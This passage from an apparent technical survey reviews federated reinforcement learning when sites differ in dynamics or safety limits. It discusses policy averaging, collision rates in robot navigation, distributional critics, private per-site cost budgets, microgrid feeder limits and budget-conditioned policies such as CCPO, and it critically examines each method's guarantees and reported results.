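To measure the effect of heterogeneity, Jin and colleagues built five sites, each mixing a common set of dynamics with its own random set. They set the heterogeneity by varying the weight on the random part from 0 to 0.8. The test problems were either "Random MDPs", which have arbitrary dynamics and rewards, or "WindyCliffs", in which an agent crosses a four-by-four grid in a wind that can blow it off a cliff. In WindyCliffs, the agent gains 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for falling. Each score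 is an average over 16,000 repetitions.

| Problem and method | Heterogeneity 0 | Heterogeneity 0.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs, QAvg | 35.42 | 33.29 | −6.0% |
| Random MDPs, SoftPAvg | 35.15 | 33.25 | −5.4% |
| Random MDPs, ProjPAvg | 34.97 | 33.38 | −4.5% |
| WindyCliffs, QAvg | 133.97 | 133.65 | −0.2% |
| WindyCliffs, SoftPAvg | 133.97 | 133.59 | −0.3% |
| WindyCliffs, ProjPAvg | 119.97 | 103.53 | −13.7% |

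Most of the losses are small. ProjPAvg loses the most on WindyCliffs, but it was already 14 points behind the other methods when all sites were identical, so part of its weakness is not due to heterogeneity. Because the best shared policy was too hard to compute, Jin and colleagues tested every policy in the common environment, without the random part. The scores therefore don't measure how the policies did at the five training sites. They also don't measure how often the agent fell, because they combine falls with slow arrivals.

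In larger simulated tasks, such as balancing poles of different lengths, the averaged networks got higher rewards than networks trained separately, both at the five training sites and at 20 new ones.

On WindyCliffs, QAvg reached the same mean return across the sites, 129.55, whether they averaged after every update or after every 16. ProjPAvg reached its highest mean return, 126.03, when the sites made eight local updates between averages. Its return fell to 90.92 when the sites trained alone and the server averaged their policies once at the end.

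These experiments assumed that each site knows its own dynamics exactly. Wang, Yang and Su (2024), in *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments*, study the more realistic case in which sites learn from sampled transitions. They prove that if sites make E updates between averagings, then for a wide range of step sizes the error after T updates can't shrink faster than in proportion to E / ((1 − γ)T). The sites may therefore eventually need about E times as many samples to reach the same accuracy. McMahan and colleagues had found that long stretches of local training greatly reduce communication, but when sites have different dynamics, such training can also require more experience, which on a real robot means more wear and accidents.

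Wang and colleagues also found in simulation that the error falls quickly at first, then rises and levels off, unless the step size is very small. An operator who watches only the early rounds could underestimate the final error.

### A convergence result for random policies

Since the best shared policy may have to be random, Labbi and colleagues analyse an algorithm that can learn random policies. Each site improves a softmax policy for several steps on its own data, and the server averages the parameters, much as in SoftPAvg. They measure how far the shared policy's average return falls short of what the sites would average if each used its own best policy. A single policy generally can't close that gap, so the guarantee is that the expected shortfall can be brought to within any chosen ε of a floor. Part of this floor depends on how much the sites differ, and that part disappears when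 they are identical.

The basic version needs a number of communication rounds proportional to 1/ε. A second version needs only about log(1/ε) rounds. It gives the policy a small bonus for randomness, and its server raises any action probability that has become too small. In both versions, doubling the number of sites roughly halves the data each site has to collect, up to a limit. Labbi and colleagues describe this as the first proof that federated policy averaging gets close to the best achievable return when dynamics differ. They say the earlier analysis of PAvg shows only that training reaches a point where small changes no longer help.

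The form of the result is more useful than its numbers. The basic version assumes that training never comes too close to ruling out a good action, which Labbi and colleagues call restrictive. The second version drops this assumption, but its floor is inversely proportional to the square of the smallest probability the server allows. With the settings of their own grid experiment, the formula puts that probability below e^(−1,000,000), so the shortfall it allows is far larger than any possible return.

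In practice the algorithm did much better than that. Labbi and colleagues tested it on sites where opposite actions lead to the reward, much like the two doors, and both versions learned better policies than federated Q-learning. They measured only return, over four runs.

### Keeping part of the model at each site

A shared policy has to compromise because nothing in its input identifies the site. Jin and colleagues therefore give each site its own embedding, a short list of numbers that the network receives along with the state. The sites average all the other parameters but keep their embeddings private, so one network behaves as a different policy at each site. For the two doors, an embedding of a single number would be enough.

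A new site can keep the shared network as it is and learn only its own embedding. In the simulated control tasks, private embeddings raised the mean return at the training sites. At new sites, adjusting the embedding alone worked better than adjusting the whole network or changing nothing. Jin and colleagues again measured only return. Learning an embedding requires trial runs at the new site, and the method doesn't limit what can go wrong during them.

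Hospitals can't run such trials on patients. In *Federated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and colleagues use a model for data from several sites. According to *Beyond Easy Clients*, they learn treatment policies from existing clinical records.

Averaging parameters also requires every site to use the same network architecture, but distillation does not. In a typical scheme, the sites run their policies on a common set of states, combine the outputs, and train each network to match the combination. *FedHPD* (2025) applies policy distillation to agents that differ from one another, alternating several rounds of local training with periodic sharing. It is designed to reduce the experience the agents need, not to limit accidents. Distillation does not resolve conflicts between sites. If one policy always goes left and the other always goes right, averaging their outputs produces a policy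 that goes each way half the time.

When actions are continuous, averaging two policies can produce one that is worse than either. If one robot passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average steering angle leads straight into it. *FedGuide* tries to prevent this by sharing models of behaviour instead of policies. Each site trains a diffusion model on its recorded data to learn which actions occur in each state, whether or not they earned much reward. The policy and the networks that estimate future reward stay local.

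In FedGuide, the server maintains several expert models and compares each site's model with them. It divides each site's assignment among the experts according to similarity, then updates each expert as a weighted average of the site models assigned to it. Each site receives its own mixture of experts, and local training penalises the policy for deviating from it. In a demonstration with four separate reward peaks, plain federated averaging drew all the sites to one peak, while the FedGuide policies covered all four.

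The paper's most informative comparison is with a variant that differs only in also averaging the policies. The variant's return fluctuated more over the last 20 rounds in all nine settings for which the paper gives figures. On the reaching arm, the standard deviation was 38 per cent of the mean return with policy averaging and 5 per cent without it. This suggests that averaging policies itself contributes to instability, although dividing by the mean exaggerates the fluctuation of a policy with a low return.

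An older method achieved a higher return than FedGuide on a harder version of a one-legged hopping task. On ten different manipulation tasks, the return rose only from 767 to 939 because the sites had little behaviour in common. All the tests were in simulation and measured return. A policy that stays close to recorded behaviour is also only as safe as that behaviour.

### Robot navigation: counting collisions

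Two of the 2026 papers do count accidents. *Beyond Easy Clients* trains eight simulated wheeled robots, each in its own small arena, to reach a goal. The robots share the policy network but keep their experience and their critics, the networks that estimate future reward, local. Four of the arenas are empty, two have randomly placed pillars and two have a fixed grid of pillars. The robots in empty arenas master the task after about 30 of the 60 rounds, but equal weighting still gives them half the weight in the average.

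FedDIA, the method proposed in the paper, changes the weights. Each robot measures the return of the shared policy in its own arena before local training, and the return of its updated policy afterwards. The difference is the improvement, I. The difficulty of the arena, D, is estimated from the first return, with a lower return indicating a harder arena. Both I and D are rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the robot's score is I × (1 + D). Robots with higher scores get larger weights, and a robot that has stopped improving gets the smallest weight however difficult its arena is.

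The shared policy reached the goal in 75.5 per cent of runs across five types of arena, two of them new, against 68.7 per cent with equal weights. Weighting the robots by their return gave only 57.9 per cent, because it favours the easiest arenas. It is unclear how much the difficulty term helps. In a smaller test, success was 36.4 per cent with it and 29.6 per cent without it, but the standard deviations were around 8 points.

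The researchers then placed the robots in a simulated warehouse and a furnished living space, without further training. The table gives percentages of runs, and the remaining runs timed out.

| Training | Warehouse: reached goal | Warehouse: collided | Living space: reached goal | Living space: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, equal weights | 49.4 | 32.2 | 61.3 | 12.9 |
| Federated, weighted by return | 36.1 | 53.0 | 52.7 | 35.8 |
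| FedDIA | 61.6 | 20.6 | 74.8 | 6.4 |
| Alone, random pillars | 38.3 | 14.5 | 37.1 | 7.0 |
| Alone, grid of pillars | 33.0 | 11.2 | 22.6 | 1.7 |

The robot that trained alone among a grid of pillars had the fewest collisions of these five, but mostly because it often timed out before reaching its destination. In the living space, this happened in three quarters of its runs. Per successful arrival, it and FedDIA collided about equally often, with one collision for every three arrivals in the warehouse. Collision rates therefore have to be read together with success rates.

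FedDIA clearly improves on equal weights, but a robot that collides in a fifth of its runs would break almost any local limit. The reward helps explain this rate, since reaching the goal earns 200 points and a collision loses 40. Counting only those two terms, a robot that collides in four of every five attempts and reaches the goal in the other still scores better on average than one that stands still. Changing the averaging weights doesn't change that trade-off.

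### Sharing predictions of bad outcomes

Millard, Alm and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization*, keep the policies local and share only the critics. A distributional critic predicts the range of possible returns as a list of quantiles, rather than just the average as an ordinary critic does, so it also estimates how bad the worst runs will be.

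Averaging critics from different sites can erase this information. Suppose the return at one site is always 100, while at another it is 100 in most runs but 0 in the worst 5 per cent. If the server averages the two predictions quantile by quantile, the forecast for the worst 5 per cent becomes 50, which is too low for the first site and much too high for the second. Averaging the networks' parameters has a similar effect, which Millard and colleagues call mean-smearing.

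Local training gives extra weight to the average return in the worst runs, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Each site also stores its critic's predictions from recent rounds and combines them into a reference that gives more weight to the more pessimistic ones. When the averaged critic arrives from the server, the site limits how far that critic's predictions can move from the reference.

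Millard and colleagues tested the method in a simulated warehouse with six sites and on a simulated motorway with five, with 30 repetitions of each. In the warehouse, a "catastrophe" occurs when a robot enters a hazardous cell and a random trigger goes off. On the motorway, an "accident" is any episode with a collision.

| Method | Warehouse: return | Warehouse: catastrophes | Motorway: return | Motorway: accidents |
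|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each site alone | 483 | 3.2% | 23.2 | 81.1% |
| Averaged critics | 555 | 2.4% | 27.8 | 73.6% |
| Averaged critics, CVaR | 545 | 2.0% | 30.2 | 67.8% |
| Averaged critics, CVaR and reference | 436 | 1.7% | 31.2 | 65.3% |

Sharing critics reduced accidents in both tests even without the additions, so averaging across different sites doesn't always make them less safe. In the warehouse, the reference lowered the catastrophe rate further but cut the return by a fifth, to below the sites' return without sharing. On the motorway it improved both safety and return, although the drop in accidents from 67.8 to 65.3 per cent is only about one and a half standard errors and could be chance.

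The method makes bad outcomes less frequent but sets no limit on them, and the safest drivers still had an accident in almost two thirds of episodes. Because the policies never leave their sites, a new site would receive only a critic. It would have to train its own policy, and have accidents while doing so, before it could benefit.

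## Shared training when each site has its own limit

Millard and colleagues made accidents rarer but set no limit on them, whereas Jin and colleagues (2024) set a limit for each site. All N sites have the same states, actions, rewards and dynamics, but each site i has its own cost function and budget d_i, which the other sites cannot observe. The aim is to find a single policy that earns as much reward as possible while staying within every budget.

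### A Lagrangian for each site

A learner that could observe all the costs would put a price on each of them and maximise

L_0 = J_r(π) + Σ λ_i (d_i − J_c^i(π)),

where J_c^i(π) is the policy's expected cost under site i's cost function and λ_i is the multiplier for that cost. No single site can calculate this sum, so Jin and colleagues split it into N local Lagrangians:

L_i = J_r(π)/N + λ_i (d_i − J_c^i(π)).

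Each one contains only quantities that site i can measure, and together they add up to L_0. Training repeats four steps.

1. The server sends the current policy to every site.
2. Each site runs the policy and estimates its expected reward and its expected cost under the local cost function.
3. The site changes its copy of the policy to raise L_i. It raises λ_i if the cost is over budget and lowers it if the cost is under budget.
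4. After E repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the server averages the policies with equal weights. Each site keeps its own multiplier for the next round.

At each site, the reward has only 1/N of its usual weight, so the site's own cost matters more than in L_0. Averaging across sites restores the balance. If the sites average after every update and use plain gradient steps, their average step points in the same direction as that of a learner with access to every site, and is 1/N as long. With more local updates per round, each site's policy drifts towards its own limit before the server averages the policies again.

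In the pseudocode, the sites also report their multipliers in case the server uses them to combine the policies. An equal-weight average doesn't need them, and it may be better to keep them private. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* that sharing multipliers with everyone can expose private information about a site, and they let agents exchange sensitive parameters only with their immediate neighbours.

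### What the guarantee covers

Jin and colleagues prove that after T updates, both the shortfall in reward and the total overspending across sites are at most of the order of

|A| E N / (√T (1 − γ)³),

leaving out logarithms and constants, plus a remainder that doesn't shrink with T. |A| is the number of actions. The remainder comes from the limits of what the policy's parameters can represent and from the finite number of samples behind each update. Halving the main error takes four times as many updates. With a discount factor of 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ is a million, so the formula is useful for how the error scales but not for predicting its size.

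The error grows with the number of sites, and doubling that number quadruples the updates needed for the same accuracy. But in the algorithms of Labbi and colleagues, extra sites reduce the data that each one has to collect. Those algorithms optimise an average, which becomes easier to estimate as more sites contribute, whereas here every new site adds a separate requirement. According to Jin and colleagues, the known bounds for a single learner that sees all N costs also grow with N.

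The proof depends on three main assumptions. All sites must have identical dynamics, so the proof doesn't cover the delivery cart's wet and dry floors. The policy class must be rich enough to come arbitrarily close to any policy. Some policy must also meet every budget with a margin ξ to spare. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal multipliers then sum to at most 1/((1 − γ)ξ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100 for a margin of 1 and 10,000 for a margin of 0.01, so the multipliers can be very large when even the best policy can barely meet all the limits.

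The guarantee also applies to the average cost of a policy drawn at random from all those that training produced. Suppose a site has a budget of 20, and half of the policies have a cost of 0 and the other half a cost of 40. The average meets the budget, but a single policy drawn and installed at the site has an even chance of exceeding it. Training with multipliers can produce such a mix because it tends to oscillate. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports that intermediate policies often break their constraints even where the method converges to a safe one.

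### Tests with private limits

Jin and colleagues tested the method on a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares with three hazard zones. Each zone had its own cost function, which added 10 for every entry and had a limit of 1.5. Ignoring discounting, that allows about one entry into each zone in every seven runs. The federated policy stayed within all three limits. It got about as much reward as a learner that had access to all three costs, and its results varied less. On small, randomly generated problems with four sites, the federated policy also came close to a learner with access to all the costs, in both reward and cost.

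Three further tests used neural networks, with two sites in each. In the pole-balancing task, the two sites penalised neighbouring strips of the track, so a cart that avoided one site's strips could easily come to rest in the other's. In another task, a two-link arm had to swing its free end upwards. One site penalised pushing and the other penalised pulling while the upper link was within a certain range of angles. In these two tasks and a third with continuous actions, the federated policy met both limits, but no policy trained at a single site did. In the windy grid and the three neural-network tasks, one policy could meet every site's limit, and the dynamics were the same at every site.

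### Limits that no shared policy can meet

Sometimes no shared policy can meet every site's limit, even though each limit is easy to meet separately. Suppose a robot can move fast or slowly at each step. At one site, at most 30 per cent of its steps may be fast, to protect the floor. At another, at least 50 per cent must be fast, or a conveyor backs up. If the dynamics are identical and the policy can't tell the sites apart, its rate of fast steps is the same at both, so it can't meet both limits.

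This conflict makes the multipliers grow. If the fast-step rate is x and the step size is η, one update changes the first site's multiplier by η(x − 0.3) and the second site's by η(0.5 − x). Their sum therefore rises by at least 0.2η at every update, whatever the policy does. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows the effect in a simulation where an agent had to meet an impossible constraint, never touching the ground. The multiplier rose without end, the network that estimates future reward diverged, and the agent's performance collapsed.

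Jin and colleagues capped their multipliers at 1 in the pole-balancing task and at 10 on the grid. A cap prevents the collapse but can hide the conflict between limits. With a cap of C, training in effect maximises reward minus C times the total amount by which the limits are exceeded. In the robot example, every rate between 0.3 and 0.5 exceeds the limits by a total of 0.2, so the penalty is the same across that range and only the reward matters. Given a high enough cap, the policy settles at 0.5 if fast steps earn more reward, which breaks the limit that protects the floor, or at 0.3 if slow steps earn more, which makes the conveyor back up. The outcome does not depend on which violation is more dangerous. A developer who finds a multiplier stuck at its cap should check whether the limits are compatible.

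Even compatible limits can leave little room for the task. In *Direct Behavior Specification*, an agent learned to meet all the constraints at once but failed completely at its main task, navigation. It succeeded at both once the researchers made successful navigation a constraint too.

### Averaging two safe policies

Averaging the parameters of two policies can produce a policy that breaks a limit both originals meet. Suppose two robots pass an obstacle on opposite sides, one steering left (−1) and the other right (+1), and any steering value between −0.5 and 0.5 causes a collision. Neither robot collides, so both policies meet any limit on collisions. If the steering value is each policy's only parameter, the average policy steers straight ahead (0) and collides in every run.

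Choosing one of the two policies at random before each run avoids the problem. Each run then follows a single policy, so under the same dynamics the expected cost is the average of the two policies' expected costs, which is zero here. The choice must hold for the whole run, because if the robot needs two steps in the same direction to clear the obstacle and tosses a coin before each step, it collides half the time.

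Choosing among the policies at random can still break a site's limit if one of the policies does. If the limit is 20 and two policies have expected costs of 10 and 60 at that site, choosing each with equal probability gives an expected cost of 35. The site also has to store every policy, and someone has to measure each policy's cost under that site's dynamics.

Averaging two networks' parameters can fail even when the networks behave identically. Swapping two neurons, together with their connections, reorders the parameters without changing the network's output, so averaging the original and swapped versions may produce a network that behaves differently. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) matches the neurons before averaging, and its method outperformed the alternatives by more than 50 per cent. Matching neurons doesn't help when the policies themselves disagree, as they do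 about the obstacle.

The method of Jin and colleagues reduces both risks because every round starts from a common policy, as in ordinary federated averaging. The sites' copies have only a few updates to diverge before the next round, and the error bound grows with E, the number of those updates.

### Protecting the site that is worst off

Multipliers also cause trouble when sites are often offline. While a site is absent, its multiplier stays the same but the shared policy keeps changing, so the multiplier is out of date when the site returns. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) avoids this "dual drift" by not using multipliers. Every round, each site reports how far the current policy is above or below its limit, and the server combines the reports into one number. If that number is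 below a small threshold, all participating sites train to improve their reward. Otherwise, they all train to reduce the quantity their limits apply to. When the server averages the updates, it gives more weight to the sites with the worst results.

The combined number is a weighted average in which a site with violation g_i has a weight proportional to e^(α g_i). With α = 0 it is a plain average, and as α grows it approaches the worst site's violation. Suppose nine sites are 0.5 below their limits and one is 1 above. The plain average is −0.35, so the server would make no correction. With α = 1 the result is just below zero, which still wouldn't trigger one. With α = 5 it is 0.99, close to the worst site's violation of 1. Because α multiplies g_i, the right α depends on the units in which the sites measure their costs.

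Luo and colleagues prove that the method comes close to the best worst-site reward while keeping every site's violation small. Their proof requires each site's violation to be a convex function of the parameters. Convexity implies that the average of two acceptable models is also acceptable, which is false for the two policies in the obstacle example and not generally true of neural networks. Another weakness arises when one site has a much tighter limit than the rest, because the server detects no violation in rounds that site misses. If half of the sites take part in each round, the theoretical bound allows an error larger than the difference between that site and the others.

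In a version of the pole-balancing task where the sites differed, the worst-off site had a higher return and fewer violations under the method than under an earlier one that constrains only the average.

A policy can satisfy a constraint on the average violation across sites and still break the limit at one of them. Upadhyay, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization*, also switch between improving reward and reducing cost, but they require only the average of the sites' violations to stay at or below zero. They tested this on pole balancing with ten sites, each with its own budget. If three sites had budgets of 20, 30 and 40 and were otherwise identical, a policy with a cost of 30 would satisfy the average constraint while exceeding the first site's budget by 50%. The rule of Luo and colleagues, which constrains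 the worst site, would hold all three sites to 20.

Upadhyay and colleagues focus on a problem with any method of this type, that the server has to use a noisy estimate to decide whether to switch. If only some sites report and the server uses a fresh estimate every round, their bound on the error doesn't shrink to zero however long training lasts. It does if the server keeps a running average of past estimates. They also draw one random group of sites to check the limit and another for the update. If one group did both, rounds that triggered a correction would over-represent sites with high costs.

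*Safe-EF* (2025) applies the same idea to simulated humanoid robots, training them under a cost limit with slightly different physics for each robot. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the paper's proofs contain errors. One step would be valid only if a policy that breaks the limit could never get more reward than the best policy that respects it, but such policies often do.

### Five farms on one feeder

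A server can also take safety into account without any change to how the sites train. *Constraint-Aware Aggregation for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Microgrid Energy Coordination* (Haider and Mason, 2026) simulates five dairy farms that each have a battery and share a feeder, the line that connects them to the grid. Each farm decides how much to charge or discharge its battery based on the electricity price, the battery's charge and its own demand. In the simulation's units, the feeder can carry 12, a typical farm uses 1.5, and a battery charges at up to 2. The five farms together typically use 7.5, which leaves room for two of them to charge at full speed but not three. Farms that run the same policy and see the same price could easily all charge at once.

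After each round, the server scores every farm by R_i − V_i, where R_i is the farm's average reward and V_i is its share of the feeder's overload, in proportion to the power it drew. The server subtracts the lowest score from all the scores and uses the results as averaging weights, so the farm with the lowest score has almost no influence. Haider and Mason compared this rule with four others, first with simulated demand and then with demand based on records from Finnish and German farms. The table shows the mean violation per farm over an episode of 40 steps.

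| Weights in the average | Simulated demand | Finnish data | German data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9.77 | 12.90 | 0.92 |
| By reward | 4.04 | 7.75 | 0.79 |
| By low violation | 7.41 | 8.54 | 1.41 |
| By reward divided by violation | 9.76 | 12.13 | 1.61 |
| By reward minus violation | 0.90 | 2.26 | 0.00 |

A mean of 9.77 per farm means the feeder is overloaded by about 1.2 units at an average step, or a tenth of its capacity. At a mean of 0.90, the average overload is about 0.1 units. The new rule also improved the reward with simulated demand, from −50.71 to −16.06.

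These results come from five training runs per method, and the runs differed widely: the 0.90 has a standard deviation of 1.79. The published violation rates are consistent with two of the five runs still overloading the feeder in every test episode and the other three never doing so. The new rule beat equal weights in all five runs with simulated demand, so that comparison is fairly solid, but the others are much less certain. The rule that divides reward by violation had a mean violation of 0.90 at its best setting during tuning, but 9.76 in the final comparison.

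The violation term's contribution is also doubtful. The reward already includes a penalty for overloading the feeder, but that penalty is the same for every farm and drops out when the server subtracts the lowest score. That leaves the price of electricity, which lowers a farm's score by at least 6 for each unit of power it draws. The farm's share of the overload lowers the score by at most about 0.5 more. The new rule and the reward-only rule therefore produce very similar weights, and both favour farms that draw little power. The gap between 4.04 and 0.90 may be largely due to chance.

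The farms keep their records private, but a coordinator has to see all their actions together to calculate the overload. The farms also have to run their trials at the same time. Haider and Mason also trained three centralised controllers that saw the whole system and chose all five actions jointly. These controllers had a mean violation of about 0.02, so the task is easy for a controller with full information.

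All the farms share one limit, the feeder's capacity. The rule doesn't protect a farm that has a stricter limit of its own, such as an old cable, because the server never receives information about violations of that limit.

### A separate model for each site

Sites with incompatible limits can still learn from one another if each keeps its own model. Ebrahimi, Burbano and Yousefian (2026), in *A Locally Penalized Cross-Estimate Federated Method with Guarantees for Constrained Personalized Learning*, give site i a model x_i that must lie in a private set X_i of acceptable models. Training solves

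minimise (1/N) Σ [ f_i(x̄) + (σ_i/2) ‖x_i − x̄‖² ] subject to x_i in X_i for every site,

where x̄ is the average of all the models, f_i measures how badly a model fits site i's data, and σ_i determines how strongly site i's model is tied to the average. No model has to be acceptable at every site.

For the robot with fast and slow steps, suppose the model is just the fast-step rate, and an average rate of 0.4 best fits the data from both sites. The solution is a rate of 0.3 at the site with the delicate floor and 0.5 at the site with the conveyor. Each rate meets its site's limit, but a rate of 0.4 would violate the limit at either site.

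The algorithm, PCE-FedAvg, has every site store a copy of all N models. Each site improves the fit of the average to its own data and pulls only its own model back towards its own acceptable set. The server then averages the N copies of each model separately, so different sites' models are never merged. The sites don't have to disclose their limits, though a model at the edge of its acceptable set may reveal the limit, since every site receives it. Each site also has to send N models per round instead of one, which would be a heavy load for a hundred robots with large networks.

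Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that the squared distance between each site's model and its acceptable set falls below any chosen ε after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε. Halving the distance takes about four times as many rounds, and the models get closer to meeting their limits without necessarily meeting them exactly. The proof assumes that the f_i and the acceptable sets are convex. Limits on the size of a model's parameters, which they used in their tests on two standard image collections, define convex sets. A budget on the expected cost of a policy usually doesn't, again because of cases like the obstacle.

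A less obvious weakness is that f_i measures the fit of the average model, which no site uses. If a site's limit forces its model far from the average, that model may fit the site's data badly, but the objective accounts only for its distance from the average.

### Sharing predictions instead of decisions

Another way to keep limits local is to share only a predictive model and leave the decisions to each site. *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (Ziliaskopoulos and Vinel, 2026) studies sites that jointly train a model to predict costs, such as electricity prices. Each site gives the prediction to its own optimiser, which picks the decision with the lowest predicted cost that meets the site's constraints. A bad prediction can make the decision more expensive, but the decision will still meet the constraints if the site has described them correctly.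 This separation is harder in a CMDP, where a site has to know its dynamics before it can tell which decisions respect its budget.

The sites train the model to produce good decisions rather than accurate predictions. Differences between sites therefore matter more, because the same prediction error can be harmless under one site's constraints and lead to a bad decision under another's. Ziliaskopoulos and Vinel give an example of two sites with almost the same costs. Each site can buy up to one unit from each of two suppliers and needs at least one unit in total. The suppliers charge 1 and 1 + ε at one site, and 1 + ε and 1 at the other. However small ε is, the two sites buy everything from different suppliers. If the set of allowed decisions were a disc instead of a triangle, the best decisions would be only about ε apart.

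This jump makes it hard to guarantee that a shared model suits both sites. As ε goes to zero, the bound on the difference between the two sites' training losses also goes to zero for the disc, but not for the triangle. But the training loss is only a substitute for the real extra cost. A site that copied the other's purchase would pay only ε more, so the jump affects the theoretical guarantee more than the sites' spending.

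In one analysis, federated training helps a site when the benefit of more data exceeds a penalty for how much the site's objective and constraints differ from the group's. Statistical error typically shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so pooling ten equal datasets cuts it to roughly a third. This helps a site with few records a lot. A site that already has plenty of data and an unusual objective or constraints gains little, and may end up making worse decisions than if it had trained alone.

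Experiments on selecting items under a capacity limit and on choosing investments agreed with the theory. Shared training was more robust when the set of allowed decisions had a curved boundary than when it had corners. Ziliaskopoulos and Vinel also let each site blend its local model with the shared one, choosing the proportions that led to the best decisions on validation data. Blending reduced both the total extra cost and the harm to the worst-affected site, compared with using either model alone. This held in the simulations and in a case study with prices from PJM, which runs a large electricity market in the eastern United States. A new site without any records has no local model to blend and no validation data for choosing the proportions.

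## Policies that take the local limit as an input

A new site may have no records, but its operators can usually state its limit. A policy that takes this limit, the budget d, as an input can use it immediately. Such a policy, written π(a | s, d), can choose different actions in the same state for budgets of 2 and 0.5. Operators enter the budget after the network arrives, so they can keep it private, and sites with incompatible limits can run the same network. This would solve the delivery cart's problem at site C, where the floor is familiar and only the budget is smaller.

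### One network for many budgets

Such a policy can be trained by appending the budget to the state and using an ordinary constrained method. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that this works badly when training covers only a few budgets, because the network doesn't learn to distinguish between them. Their method, constraint-conditioned policy optimisation (CCPO), first learns how the value of an action depends on the budget, then trains the policy from those values.

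Several ordinary policies, each with its own fixed budget, collect the data. From these data CCPO learns to predict future reward and future cost, and it splits each prediction into two factors:

Q(s, a | d) = f(s, a) · z(d).

Here f(s, a) is a list of features of the state and action, z(d) is a list of weights that depends only on the budget d, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose an action has the cost features (2, 0.5) and the weights are (1, d). The predicted cost is then 2 + 0.5d, which is 12 at a budget of 20 and 32 at a budget of 60. At a budget of 40 it is 22, even if no policy ever collected data at that budget.

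The policy is trained on many budgets, including ones without data. For each budget, CCPO computes an improved set of action probabilities:

q(a | s, d) ∝ π_old(a | s, d) × exp[ (Q_r − λ_d Q_c) / η_d ].

Q_r and Q_c are the predicted reward and cost, λ_d is the Lagrange multiplier for that budget, and η_d keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones. Finding λ_d and η_d is a convex problem, so a standard solver can solve it directly for any budget. The policy network then learns to reproduce the improved probabilities across all budgets. Its parameters therefore hold a range of trade-offs between reward and cost, rather than the single fixed trade-off of an ordinary constrained policy.

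### The guarantee for unseen budgets

Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the expected cost can exceed a budget that was not used to collect data. With the constants gathered into C, it has the form

J_c(π(· | d)) − d ≤ C σ / N^β.

N is the number of training budgets, which must be evenly spread over the range of interest. The proof assumes that z(d) is close to a polynomial in d, and σ measures how far z(d) is from that polynomial. The exponent β increases with the degree of the polynomial, so a more flexible model needs fewer training budgets. C depends on the number and size of the features and on the chosen confidence level.

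The bound omits some sources of error. If z(d) were exactly a polynomial, σ would be zero and the formula would rule out overspending, but a network trained on limited data could still make mistakes. The polynomial assumption can also fail where behaviour changes abruptly with the budget. Spoor and colleagues found a task in which reward fell sharply once the budget dropped below about 20, and training only on budgets above 20 would give little indication of this drop.

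In the experiments, the training budgets were 20, 40 and 60, and the test budgets ran from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. Ten of the test budgets were new, and four of those lay outside the training range. The table gives the average amount by which simulated robots exceeded the new budgets. Each blended policy combines the two policies whose training budgets are nearest to the new budget.

| Task | CCPO | Budget appended to the state | Blended policies |
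|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.83 | 6.29 | 5.59 |
| Car-Circle | 1.49 | 12.74 | 9.14 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.47 | 14.97 | 7.23 |
| Drone-Run | 0.33 | 9.96 | 60.39 |
| Ant-Run | 3.25 | 7.76 | 0.03 |

On Drone-Run, the blended policies exceeded the new limits by 60 on average, although those limits averaged only 40. On Ant-Run, they were safer than CCPO but earned about 8 per cent less reward. Splitting the value predictions made a large difference on some tasks. Without it, the amount by which CCPO exceeded its limits on Drone-Circle rose from 0.47 to 7.74.

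CCPO sometimes exceeded even the budgets it had trained on. On Car-Circle, the published averages imply that it exceeded those three budgets by about 2, slightly more than it exceeded the new ones.

### Recomputing reward and cost for a new site

CCPO lets a site change how much cost it allows, but not what counts as a cost. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that lets a site change both, as long as the new reward and cost depend on things the system already measures.

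At every step, the system records a list of features φ, such as deliveries made and slips suffered. A site's reward is a weighted sum of these features, w_r · φ, and its cost is another weighted sum, w_c · φ. The successor features of a policy π are the discounted totals it can expect after taking action a in state s:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ Σ γ^t φ_t ].

The policy's expected reward at the new site is then w_r · ψ^π and its expected cost is w_c · ψ^π. If each slip counts as five times more serious at the new site, the operators only have to change one weight. If they don't know the weights, the system can learn them from the rewards and costs it observes.

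With several source policies available, the system can compare their predictions in every state and take the action with the highest predicted reward. If the predictions are exact, the combined policy earns at least as much as the best of its sources. It may also break the new site's limit, because this rule ignores cost. The constrained version by Feng and colleagues, SFT-CoP, instead takes the action with the highest value of

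Q_r − λ Q_c

over all source policies. They write the limit as a minimum on something desirable, such as time in safe states, but a maximum on cost is equivalent.

### Why the multiplier comes first

An invented example shows how the choice of source policy depends on λ. A company has a fast policy, predicted to make 10 deliveries with 4 slips, and a careful one, predicted to make 7 deliveries with 1 slip. At the new site, each delivery earns a reward of 2, and each slip counts as 1 against a budget of 2.

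| λ | Fast: 20 − 4λ | Careful: 14 − λ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14 | fast |
| 1 | 16 | 13 | fast |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | tie |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | careful |

The fast policy scores higher at any multiplier below 2, although it would use twice the budget. At a site where a delivery earned only 1, the scores would be 10 − 4λ and 7 − λ, so the fast policy would score higher only when λ was below 1. Copying the multiplier from that site would lead to the fast policy being chosen here.

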